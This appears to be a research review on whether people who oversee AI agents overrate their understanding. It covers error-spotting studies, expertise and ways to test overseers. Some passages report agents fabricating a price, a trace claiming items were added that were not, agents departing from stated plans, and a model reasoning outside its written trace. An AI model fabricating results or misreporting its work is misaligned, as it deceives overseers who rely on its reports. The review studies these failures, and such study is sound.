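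In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and supervised it as it worked. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had failed to find the price for a child and had estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got to the right answer. In another task, a participant believed the trace, which listed three items as added to a food order, but the basket in the browser held only two.

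The second study asked 12 people, eight of whom had also taken part in the first, to judge the agent's finished answers. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. "I think I could follow a similar process as it did," one wrote. This is close to the projection that Bonezzi and colleagues found when people judged human experts. The participant compares the agent's approach with her own, finds that they match, and infers that the agent also carried out each step properly. In the aquarium task, the agent's plan was fine, but its answer was wrong because it made up a price.

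The study also compared three experimental summaries of the trace. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements. Each summary came with its own set of tasks, so the lower figure for the flowchart may reflect harder tasks rather than a problem with showing people the process.

To catch this kind of fault, a reviewer usually has to think of a case that would break the work. Kaufman and colleagues listened to ten more programmers reason aloud about assertions. In 18 of the 29 cases where they decided an assertion was wrong, the programmers used an example that made it fail. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected a problem and used the example to confirm it. If that is typical, confidence keeps a reviewer from looking for a counterexample in the first place.

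### Information that raises confidence and little else

For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display meant to make errors easier to find. It listed the task's requirements and marked each as met, unknown or contradicted. It also listed the assumptions the agent had made, and linked everything to the relevant lines and screenshots in the trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the ordinary display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants said whether each answer was correct and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

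The researchers reported the differences as effect sizes, using a measure called Hedges' *g*. It divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores, then shrinks the result slightly because small samples tend to exaggerate it. When people accepted a wrong answer, for example, their average confidence was 3.64 with the ordinary display and 4.82 with the new one. The spread (standard deviation) was about 1.34 points and the correction is about 0.96, so

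*g* = 0.96 × (4.82 − 3.64) / 1.34 ≈ 0.85.

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The 95% interval is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Measure | Ordinary display | New display | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per verdict | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
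| Time when they found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence in all verdicts | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when they missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

When people found an error, they did so about 40 seconds faster with the new display. Accuracy was about the same, rising from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of only two verdicts out of 48. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that accuracy rose because they rejected two fewer right answers.

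More worryingly, confidence didn't help to identify wrong answers with the new display. People were about as sure when they accepted a wrong answer (4.82 on average) as when they accepted a right one (4.71). With the ordinary display, people were much less sure when they accepted a wrong answer (3.64) than a right one (5.05), so a hesitant "yes" was a useful warning.

These results come from very few people. Every interval in the table includes zero except the last, which only just excludes it. That interval was also calculated as if its 22 verdicts came from 22 people, when they came from at most 12, so the real uncertainty is larger. With several comparisons in the same study, one such result could easily be due to chance. There are also too few data to show that the display makes no difference to accuracy.

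The display may explain the false confidence. The researchers marked the requirements by hand but based the marks on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the trace wrongly claimed that the agent had met it. One participant accepted an answer after noting that the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense. A display that marked a requirement as met only after an independent check might be better, but this study didn't try that.

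Comments in code can have a similar effect. Kaufman and colleagues showed people some assertions alone and others with a comment in English that was exact, too strict, too loose or wrong. Comments made no reliable difference to accuracy overall, even when they were exact, although the researchers had predicted in a plan registered before the study that comments would help.

The comments that were too loose, which left out one of the assertion's conditions, seem to have done some harm. The odds of a correct judgement (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 0.58 times the odds with an exact comment. Compared with no comment at all, confidence was higher (4.25 against 3.99) and accuracy was lower (54.3% against 62.7%), but the paper reports the drop in accuracy only as an anecdotal difference. The researchers did not correct for making several comparisons, and the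 result for accuracy (*p* = 0.037) might not have survived a correction.

Neither result is strong alone, but both agree with Steyvers and colleagues' finding that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Feedback, failures and effort

Halfway through the coding study, participants saw how their first three solutions had done, and many learned that work they had been sure of was faulty. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second, but their average confidence on these tasks fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09.

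Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that feedback did not improve calibration. Participants' confidence ratings did stay the same, but their success nearly doubled, so the gap between confidence and success must have narrowed. An employer may prefer this outcome, though the overseer's confidence remains as uninformative as before.

Participants improved between the two rounds without checking more often. In both rounds, they went beyond the required checks in about 91% of tasks. They produced evidence of the defect in 41.7% of tasks in the first round and 57.1% in the second, and recognised the defect in 30.6% and then 54.3%. After the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, only the improvements in recognising and fixing defects were reliable. When participants had evidence of the defect in front of them, they recognised it 11 times out of 15 in the first round and 19 times out of 20 in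 the second.

The experiment had no group without feedback for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Some may also have come from suspicion of the experiment. One participant said the results made them think "there might be a trap in the questions", so they checked more thoroughly. People who oversee agents at work have less reason to expect traps.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more attentive, though briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious fault, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, though enough to justify a larger study.

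One self-rating did turn out to be somewhat informative. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions, and the average was 4.14 when they fixed the silent defect and 3.49 when they did not. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. The ratings were far less useful for comparing people. Those who generally gave themselves a 5 didn't reliably spend longer on their tasks or run more tests than those who generally gave themselves a 3.

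So participants had some idea of when they had checked more thoroughly than they usually did. But they rated thoroughness after finishing, and someone who has just found a defect has good reason to call her check thorough, so the rating may partly reflect the discovery rather than predict it. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes, against 5.8 where they did not), but some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. Still, finding a defect could have affected confidence ratings as well as thoroughness ratings, and confidence barely differed.

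### Claims to understand the agent

None of these ratings measured how well people thought they understood the agent, but Salerno and colleagues asked about this. Of their 115 survey respondents, 73.0% claimed full understanding, 24.3% claimed partial understanding and one person claimed none. The 18 practitioners whom the researchers had interviewed beforehand claimed much less, with almost half describing their understanding as partial or absent.

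The illusion of explanatory depth might explain this contrast. The survey took a few minutes and offered ready-made answers, whereas the interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes and had people talk through what their agents did. Talking it through might have exposed gaps in their understanding, as explaining a zipper does. But the interviewees were different people, answering in their own words, and the researchers warn against comparing the two groups directly. They also remark that people usually rate their understanding higher than it is, but they did not test these respondents.

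The survey answers seem inconsistent. While 62.6% of respondents had doubted whether agents were really doing what they claimed, many also claimed to understand agents fully. Of the 107 people who answered the later questions, 27.1% called agents transparent and 62.6% called them partly or conditionally transparent. Even if everyone who called agents transparent also claimed full understanding, at least 47 other people claimed to fully understand agents they did not consider fully transparent. They may have meant only that they understood the agents' output.

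#### Students who knew that they understood less

The study that comes closest to comparing claimed understanding with tested understanding suggests the opposite. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game, a variant of noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, the students answered 12 questions about their own code while most of it was hidden.

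The agent's users did much worse than the chatbot's users on two kinds of question. When asked which of two equivalent snippets was in their code, they scored 59%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, while the chatbot's users scored 96%. When asked the purpose of a piece of code, the agent's users scored 63% and the chatbot's users 86%. The two groups scored about the same, 74% and 75%, when asked how the website would behave if a piece of code changed.

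But the agent's users also said that they understood their code less well. Across both groups, students who rated their understanding higher did better on the test, and the ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in scores. Balepur and colleagues conclude that the students could generally predict how they would do. The students who used the chatbot rated their understanding 4.2 out of 5 on average. If the lowest possible rating counts as 0 and the highest as 1, that is 0.80, and their average test score was about 0.84. The two scales aren't really equivalent, but I see no sign that these students overestimated their understanding.

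This is good evidence against the idea that people working with agents are generally blind to what they don't understand. But the correlation shows only that students who understood more also claimed to understand more. It would be just as strong if every student had overrated herself by the same amount. Pooling the groups may also have inflated the correlation, since the students who used the agent were lower on both measures. The ratings might have been less informative within that group alone. These students had also asked for the code only minutes earlier and had good reason to notice that they hadn't written it.

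One possible reason the students did better is that they were judging their grasp of a whole program, and people who have let an agent write a program know roughly how much of it they have read. The programmers in the coding study had to judge whether a particular function was free of faults, and they could not learn from doing the task about a test they had not thought of.

### What were people confident about?

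Putting the ratings beside the tests makes it clearer what each study can support.

| Study | What people rated | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Confidence that the solution met every requirement | Whether it did |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Confidence in a verdict on an answer | Whether the verdict was right |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Confidence in a verdict on an assertion | Whether the verdict was right |
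| Salerno and colleagues | Understanding of the agent's behaviour | Nothing |
| Balepur and colleagues | Understanding of their own code | Questions about that code |

No row has understanding of the agent in both columns.

People can easily be confident in their verdict on an agent's work without being confident that they understand the agent. A programmer who tries a charge and an equal refund can be certain that the agent's code is wrong and have no idea why the agent ignored refunds. She can also approve the faulty version with great confidence while claiming to understand very little. A participant in the coding study described doing nearly that: "I understood the expected output but not all of the implementation." They accepted the code and ran the tests. They probably overrated the tests rather than their own understanding.

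An overseer may be confident in an agent's work because it passed automatic checks, because it passed her own tests, or because she believes agents seldom get such things wrong. Only the last reason is a belief about the agent. If her confidence turns out to be too high, a single rating does not show which reason was mistaken, and the remedy depends on which it was. She needs better tests if she trusted weak ones, but if she misunderstands the agent, she might write excellent tests for the wrong risks.

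Overseers need three kinds of understanding: they must recognise faulty work, predict what an agent will do, and explain why it did something. These studies provide almost no evidence about the last two. The evidence on recognising faulty work is fairly consistent. People miss many faults that aren't obvious, and their confidence is little guide to whether they have missed any. On the hardest tasks, they clearly overestimate themselves.

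It is unclear how far the result about faults applies to ordinary work. The samples were small, particularly the groups of 12. The researchers chose or planted the errors and decided how common they would be. If only one piece of work in 50 were faulty, the same steady confidence would be right far more often. The tasks took minutes and used code or questions that participants had never seen and had no stake in. One programmer said the tasks felt too low-stakes to be worth more effort. An overseer might catch more faults in her own project because she knows it, or fewer because a real change can touch dozens of files and doesn't come with a numbered list of requirements to test it against.

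### The missing experiment

One direct test would ask overseers to rate how well they understand an agent, explain what it did, and then rate their understanding again. Another would ask them to predict the agent's next action and say how sure they are. Three searches of a large preprint server for work from 2025 onwards found no study of either kind. The searches did not cover the wider web, medical databases or news, so such a study may exist.

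The searches did find several studies with some of the necessary parts. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), people worked with an agent that edited spreadsheets. After each task, they explained aloud what it had done and why, and raters scored the depth of each explanation by counting its relevant points. In a final questionnaire, participants also rated their ability to understand the AI. The explanations are somewhat like a test, but their scores and the self-ratings use different scales. Comparing them could show whether people who rated themselves higher explained more, but not whether they overrated themselves.

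In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) checked more carefully whether explanations were correct. Ten experienced developers used an agent to add features to an unfamiliar program, then explained their solutions. The researchers graded each explanation against the code the developer had submitted. For eight of the ten, the quality of the explanation matched the test results. Of the other two, one passed most of the tests but couldn't explain the solution, and one passed few tests but explained the solution well. Overseers who take working code as proof that they understand it would sometimes be wrong, though a sample of ten is too small to estimate how often.

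Other researchers have tested memory or prediction. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) measured understanding as short-term recall. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), people watched simple scripted characters move around a grid and predicted their next five steps. Adding a confidence rating to each prediction would make this a test of overestimation, but a scripted character on a grid has far fewer options than an agent with a browser and files.

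Even research on how programmers understand code has mostly overlooked how well they understand their own code, which is the nearest equivalent to how well supervisors understand their agents. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) cites a survey of 95 code comprehension experiments and found none that measured participants' understanding of code they had written. Before agents, researchers could reasonably assume that people understood their own code.

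## Does expertise protect an overseer?

Experienced overseers should catch more of an agent's mistakes, but they may also be more confident that they have caught them all. Suppose a beginner finds four of ten planted faults and thinks she found five, while an expert finds seven and thinks she found nine. The expert does better but overestimates herself by two faults, compared with one for the beginner. Expertise narrows the gap between perceived and tested understanding only if it raises performance more than it raises confidence.

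"Expertise" can mean knowing the task, knowing how to use agents, or knowing how AI models work. These don't always go together. A data scientist may be new to agents, and an engineer who trains language models may know nothing about the payroll records an agent is analysing.

### Knowing the task

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, 20 professionals at a large technology company attempted part of a real hiring test for data scientists. Five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. They had 30 minutes and a coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The instructions stated that the data did not record who had left, so participants had to create a stand-in for that information.

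Left to itself, the agent did this in a circular way that data scientists call label leakage. For example, it might label everyone who works long hours and attends few meetings as likely to leave, then train a model to predict that label from hours and meetings. The model would score very well, but only because it reproduces the agent's own rule, so the score would not show whether it can predict who leaves.

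Afterwards, the researchers checked whether participants could say what model they had built, how it defined leaving, which facts it used, what the data lacked and whether there was any leakage. Each result below excludes participants who had not got far enough for the question to apply.

| Measure | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for understanding | 51% | 22% |
| Could explain which facts the model used | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
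| Built a model with label leakage | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |
| Average score for sound methods | 59% | 50% |
| Finished a working analysis with example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |

Eleven people, including four experts, had leakage in their models, and none of them noticed it. Only two participants recognised or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were data scientists. Task knowledge therefore seems to help, but it was far from enough.

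The experts' scores also varied widely. Three of the eight scored zero for understanding, while no novice scored above 60%. One expert who understood little had handed the work to three further agents and ran out of time before he could review the result. Across all participants, understanding correlated strongly (0.73) with how much of the work people had kept for themselves. An expert who delegates everything may understand no more than a novice.

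With so few people, the gap in average understanding could be due to chance. The researchers also judged expertise by asking people about their years of experience, how often they used each skill and how confident they were in it. Someone who overrates her skills would have looked more expert, so this is a poor way to find out whether experts overrate themselves.

The study's closest comparison of beliefs with behaviour concerns involvement. Before the task, participants rated how much control they keep when working with AI, on a five-point scale from full automation to full human involvement. The researchers then rated the recording of each session on the same scale. On average, novices claimed 1.08 points more involvement than they showed, while experts claimed 0.12 points less. No novice claimed less than they showed. One designer who had described his work as led by humans sent the agent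 only two prompts all session, one of which contained the pasted instructions.

This may not show better self-knowledge among experts, because participants were describing their usual work, and novices may well take more control of tasks they know. Degree of participation is also different from degree of understanding. The researchers asked participants to rate their own understanding after the task, but their main results do not compare those ratings with the test scores of experts and novices.

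In this study, people who trusted agents more beforehand were more confident in their work (correlation 0.68), although it was no better. Experts tended to be more trusting (correlation 0.51). Expertise may therefore have raised confidence by increasing trust, but a sample of 20 people is too small to establish this.

Participants also reviewed a flawed analysis without any AI. Most caught errors visible in the text, such as a decision to leave out everyone who did not use the tool under study. Almost nobody caught errors that required checking a claim against the numbers. For example, all 20 participants, including the data scientists, missed an error where the analysis reported correlations of about −0.005, which is practically zero, and then explained what a negative relationship would mean.

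#### Clinicians and wrong advice

Experts did much better in a medical study by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, which Zewe describes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Non-experts judged whether a mole was cancerous, and primary care clinicians identified possible diagnoses for a skin condition. Both groups saw an AI model's prediction, either alone or with a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from a language model.

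The non-experts became more accurate with the model's help, mostly because they followed it and it was usually right. They also followed it when it was wrong, especially when a language model explained the prediction, and those explanations made them more confident in their wrong answers. Wrong predictions did not mislead the clinicians, who performed best when they saw the prediction without an explanation.

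Orson Xu, the study's lead author, thinks clinicians make their own diagnosis first and check the AI's against it, while non-experts use the AI's explanation to form an opinion. Two other findings support this. People who did worst without the AI deferred to it most, and people deferred more when they saw the explanation before attempting a diagnosis. If Xu is right, task knowledge protects overseers only if they use it before reading the agent's answer. Overseers who receive the result of an hour of an agent's work seldom have their own answer to compare it with.

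The two groups did different tasks, which weakens the comparison between them. It would have been fairer to give both groups the same pictures and the same question. Zewe also reports no confidence ratings for the clinicians, so the study shows that they resisted bad advice, but not whether they knew how reliable their own judgements were.

#### Forgetting what one used to know

There is some evidence that formal training makes people overrate their own understanding. Fisher and Keil's *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) found that expertise made people more confident that they could explain things, and that the limits of their understanding surprised them once they tried. People with more education judged themselves accurately on subjects they knew only from everyday life, but overrated how well they could explain subjects they had formally studied.

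Fisher and Keil attribute this to forgetting. A person who once passed an exam on a subject remembers having understood it but doesn't notice how much of the detail she has forgotten. If they are right, a developer who stops writing code may gradually lose the details she needs to check an agent's work while still thinking of herself as an expert. Nobody seems to have tested this with overseers, but several developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they felt distant from code they had not written, and one spent a long time finding out how to change a font size.

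These findings are compatible with the medical study because the two concern different kinds of understanding. A doctor who can't fully explain how a skin disease develops may still recognise it immediately. Training could therefore make an overseer better at spotting faults but also lead her to overestimate how well she can explain what she sees.

### Experience with agents

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and twelve used agents every day.

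They had learned some useful habits. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others divided work into small pieces that they could test separately. Another had found that correcting an agent halfway through a task rarely worked, so it was better to stop, rewrite the request and start again. These habits probably prevent mistakes, although an interview can't show how many.

The same developers also relied on shortcuts when reviewing finished work, each of which is reasonable in some conditions and fails in others.

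Reading an agent's plan instead of its code is quicker because the plan is much shorter, and it can reveal that the agent has misunderstood the request. But the plan is a poor guide if the agent later departs from it, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found agents often do. The plan also won't show whether the agent carried out a step badly, as in the database repair.

An overseer can mistake passing tests for proof that the code works. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could treat the code as a "complete black box". That is true only if the tests cover everything the code should do, and the silent defects in the programming experiment survived because the tests were incomplete. The risk is greater when the agent also writes the tests, because an agent that overlooked refunds in a billing function will probably not write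 a test for them. Another developer reduced this risk by agreeing on the test cases beforehand and asking the agent to show the results. But this protects him only against problems that he or the agent thought of, and only if the agent really ran the tests.

One developer checked the agent's work by eye, skimming the name and inputs of each new function and asking the agent about any that seemed unnecessary. This is a good way to find something that doesn't belong, but a missing step or a plausible wrong number doesn't stand out. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites one study in which looking over data by eye was a successful check and another in which it made people overconfident in wrong results. It also describes 22 professional analysts who first checked what the AI had done, and examined whether the results made sense only after something looked off. Label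 leakage would easily pass such a review, because its most visible symptom is an impressive score.

A developer who gave the same request to two agents felt more confident when their reports agreed. Agreement is good evidence if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but weak evidence if the request left something out, because both agents may fill the gap in the same wrong way.

Some developers also simply trusted the agent in areas they didn't know, where they were least able to notice a failure.

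Several of the developers knew that the testing shortcut depends on the quality of the tests, so they may have accepted a known risk to save time rather than overrated the shortcut. The interviews don't show which explanation is right. They do show that experienced users rely on shortcuts, but because they included no beginners for comparison, they don't show whether experience makes people better or worse at judging how well those shortcuts work.

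An overseer learns little from experience about silent defects that nobody reports, because she may count the sessions that produced them as successes. Even experienced people can misjudge results they could have measured. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* cites a study by Becker and colleagues in which open-source developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 20% slower. They had presumably noticed the time AI saved more than the time it added. The tools have changed since then, and the finding concerns speed rather than understanding.

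Experience may have raised pilots' confidence without improving their explanations of the automation. In one study, more experienced pilots were less likely to admit to gaps in their knowledge of it, but in another they were no better than less experienced pilots at explaining its unexpected behavior. The two studies involved different pilots, aircraft and decades, so this inference is tentative.

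Knowledge of agents also goes out of date faster than knowledge of aircraft. One of the developers said in 2025 that an agent "starts doing random things" after 30 minutes to an hour of work. That may have been true of the agents he used, but if he expects the same of a newer one, he may watch for trouble at the wrong time and still feel well informed.

### Knowing how AI models work

Researchers did poorly on one test of a skill closely related to predicting how language models behave, although people who build or study these models might be expected to predict their behaviour better than other users. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 researchers which of two published ideas had worked better in experiments. A pair might be two methods for tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. Each researcher judged pairs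 from a topic they knew, and 68% had published on that topic. Five people judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on each judgement.

The majority was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), where guessing would average 50%. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. Even combining the results of the best researcher on each topic gives only 60%, and that figure is inflated because Wen and colleagues picked the best researchers after seeing their scores.

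Individual researchers agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, which sounds like a shared professional judgement. But each person's own vote counts towards the majority, so some agreement is automatic. If five people toss coins, there are 32 equally likely results. In 2 of them all five match, in 10 the split is four to one, and in 20 it is three to two. A coin-tosser therefore agrees with the majority, on average,

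(2 × 5 + 10 × 4 + 20 × 3) / (32 × 5) = 110 / 160 = 68.75%

of the time. The researchers agreed with one another only a little more than coin-tossers would have, and where they did share intuitions, these were not much help. One such intuition may have been that complicated ideas work better, since people often chose wrongly when the more mathematical idea was the one that had failed.

This is evidence that the researchers predicted poorly, but not that they overestimated how well they could predict. Wen and colleagues did not ask them how confident they were, so the researchers may have known they were guessing. They were also judging the results of whole research projects, which is a different task from predicting an agent's next step.

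A later study concerns something closer to a model's behaviour, but its forecasters are AI systems. Training a model on examples with one narrow flaw can make it misbehave much more widely. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether forecasters could predict this from the training examples. On cases where guessing would score 50%, two leading models scored 48.8% and 51.0%. A more structured method, which combined ratings of the training data with how often each kind of misbehaviour had appeared before, scored 69.7%. Models asked to forecast their own behaviour did worse than chance.

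The training data therefore contained useful clues that reading it directly did not reveal. Chen and colleagues tested no people, so it is unclear whether human experts would have noticed those clues or realized they had missed them. Overseers of commercial agents usually can't see the training data anyway.

#### What specialists claim to understand

Interpretability researchers study how the computations inside a model produce its behaviour. They are probably the people best placed to understand AI models in depth, but many claim to understand only a little. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in its Transformer Circuits Thread that their method for tracing a model's internal steps gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Amodei,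 the company's chief executive, has written that nobody knows at a precise level why a model chooses one word over another.

Two leading groups have since changed direction. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was moving away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand its models' mechanisms fully, but Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year. Lindsey gives practical reasons, including a growing need to investigate misbehaviour by current models. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal.

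Cammarata is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, the small computing units inside a model, even in very large models. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, replies that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques for doing this work on models whose designs are secret. Even if they do, knowing what each neuron responds to would not necessarily let anyone predict what an agent will do during an hour of work.

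These specialists' modesty is the opposite of the illusion of explanatory depth. They have repeatedly tried to explain models in detail and in public, and found it hard. But they were describing how much their field knows, not rating their own understanding and then checking it against a test. A researcher who admits she can't explain a model may still be overconfident that the code it writes is correct.

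Knowledge of AI may help an overseer most by making her more cautious. Lindsey reports that one of Anthropic's newest models, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An overseer who knows this will not assume that a trace shows all of the model's reasoning. She won't necessarily find more faults, but she has less reason to think she has seen everything.

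### Does any of this narrow the gap?

The case that expertise improves oversight is strongest for knowledge of the task, particularly when the overseer forms her own view before seeing the agent's. The case for experience with agents rests mostly on habits that sound sensible. No one has yet shown that knowing how models work helps people find faults.

It is much less clear whether any kind of expertise makes people better judges of their own understanding. In the data-science study, novices overstated their involvement and experts did not, but Fisher and Keil found that people overestimated their understanding in the very areas where they had the most training. Results from the 13 participants who knew formal methods in the capture-the-flag experiment suggest that expertise may improve performance without making people's confidence a better indicator of whether they are right.

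Comparing experts and novices on the same seeded faults would not by itself show whether expertise protects overseers from overestimating their understanding. Experts find the same faults easier to spot, and people overestimate themselves less on easy tasks, so experts would tend to look better calibrated even if they were no better at judging their own abilities. A fair test would also give the experts faults hard enough that they missed as many as the novices did, and then ask both groups how many they thought they had found.

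## How can overestimation be detected in a particular overseer?

Suppose a company wants to know whether one developer overrates her understanding of the coding agent whose work she approves. Results from other people give only an average, and she may be far above or below it. The company has to find out how well she thinks she understands the agent, then test her on something with a known answer. It could ask her to explain one of the agent's behaviours, predict its actions, look for planted faults, or answer questions during a live run. These tests measure different things, and each can make a good overseer look overconfident or a poor one look sound.

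### Explaining one behaviour

The simplest test adapts the experiments on how well people understand zippers. An examiner picks one specific behaviour, such as how the agent decides that a bug is fixed, because an overseer asked about the agent as a whole may explain how to use it instead. The overseer rates her understanding of that behaviour from 1 to 7, explains it step by step, and rates it again. Meyers and colleagues gave their participants a clear start and end point for the explanation. For example, they asked how a quartz watch keeps time between one movement of the second hand and the next. Similarly, an overseer might explain what happens between the agent reading the test results and announcing that it has finished.

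This takes only a few minutes, but it is a weak test of one person. Ratings for things people had explained fell by less than half a point on average, while a single person's rating can only change by whole points. Ratings also fall for things people have not explained, so a one-point drop is hard to interpret. An unchanged rating is also hard to interpret, because people can be satisfied with their own explanation when it is fluent but wrong.

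The examiner can learn more by testing the overseer's explanation. If the overseer says that the agent stops as soon as the tests pass, the examiner can give the agent a task where the tests pass but an obvious requirement is unmet, and see whether it stops. Mueller and colleagues mention another check, asking people why an AI system might fail. The examiner could compare the overseer's answers with the failures in the agent's records.

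Johnson, Murphy and Messer (2016), in *Reflecting on explanatory ability*, found a faster alternative to writing explanations. Just before rating their understanding of an object, people briefly considered how well they could explain it to an expert, step by step, with no gaps in the causal chain. For complex objects, this reduced overestimation almost as much as writing a full explanation and was 20 times faster. Jarrett (2016), in *Most of us are overconfident about how much we understand things*, reports that five seconds of reflection worked as well as twenty, which suggests that people were not silently composing an explanation. Telling people just to reflect on their understanding reduced overestimation much less. The researchers think the full instruction makes people notice how complicated the object is, which would explain why it worked less well for simple objects.

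Reflection is more useful for getting a careful rating from an overseer than for testing that rating, because it produces no explanation that anyone can check. An examiner could ask her to reflect on how well she understands ten of the agent's behaviours, then test her on the ones she still thinks she understands well.

### Predicting what the agent will do

A prediction is a better test than a second rating because it can be checked against what the agent did. The examiner collects recorded runs that the overseer has not seen and stops each one just before a consequential action, such as deleting a file, changing a database, asking for permission or declaring the task finished. The overseer picks from a short list what she thinks the agent did next and gives the probability that she is right.

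*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes this from a harder, counterfactual version, in which the overseer sees what the agent did in one case and predicts what it would do if one thing changed. She might watch the agent delete a temporary folder, then predict what it would do if the folder contained a file someone had edited that morning. The examiner then makes the change and runs the agent again. This comes closer to testing whether she knows what the agent's behaviour depends on.

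The options on the list should be coarse. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that a reader may be able to tell that a news summary will mention an opening ceremony, but not the exact wording. Similarly, an overseer can reasonably predict whether the agent will edit the program or the test, but not the exact text it will write. She should also be able to answer "I can't tell", which *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) includes in its formal definition of such predictions. The examiner has to report how often she gives that answer, because someone who answers only the easy questions will look very well calibrated.

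Agents also vary from run to run. If an agent deletes the folder in seven of ten repeats, an overseer who gave deletion a 70% chance has judged it accurately, even though a single run may go the other way. The examiner should therefore repeat each changed run several times. Running these repeats, and setting up safe copies of files and databases for them, is the most demanding part of the method.

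Hong and Roth (2026) used a simple form of this method in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. They showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question and the answer given by GPT-4, by then an old model, and asked them to predict its answer to a modified question. In a second phase, the volunteers also saw the model's explanation of its first answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With about 700 predictions in each phase, a two-point rise could easily be chance. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but their results from the volunteers show a large gain in confidence without a clear gain in accuracy.

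The volunteers also wrote a short reason for each guess, and these reasons show how predictions can mislead an examiner. Many people did well on slightly reworded questions by assuming that the model would give the same answer again. This works without understanding the model, so an overseer's score means little until the examiner compares it with the score of a simple rule such as "the agent does what it usually does". One volunteer relied on an explanation's comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, which did not determine the model's next answer. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) recommends combining predictions with interviews. Asking for reasons on even a few items would help to separate lucky guesses from informed ones.

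### Reviewing work with planted faults

Overseers mostly have to decide whether finished work is good enough, and an examiner can test this directly by planting faults. The examiner puts a known fault into some pieces of the agent's finished work and mixes them with pieces that have passed a thorough independent check. The overseer accepts or rejects each piece and gives the probability that it is faulty. At the end, she estimates how many of the faulty pieces she caught. The coding study with silent defects used much the same approach, but with only two such defects per person.

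Airports have done this routinely for years. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. The security officer presses a button when she suspects something, and the machine immediately shows whether the item was artificial. If it was, the machine removes it and she examines the bag again. The company would need an equivalent of that last step, so that no planted fault reaches a real product.

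Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million of these artificial threats, shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. To find out how many an officer has to see before her hit rate, the share she detects, consistently distinguishes her from her colleagues, they split each officer's results into two halves. They then measured how well the halves agreed across officers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A value of 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but experts recommend at least 0.8 if the result has consequences for the officer. On average over the eight half-years, agreement reached 0.7 after 125 artificial threats per officer, 0.8 after 214 and 0.9 after 481.

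A standard formula predicted these gains well. If a test has consistency *r*, a test *k* times as long has consistency

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

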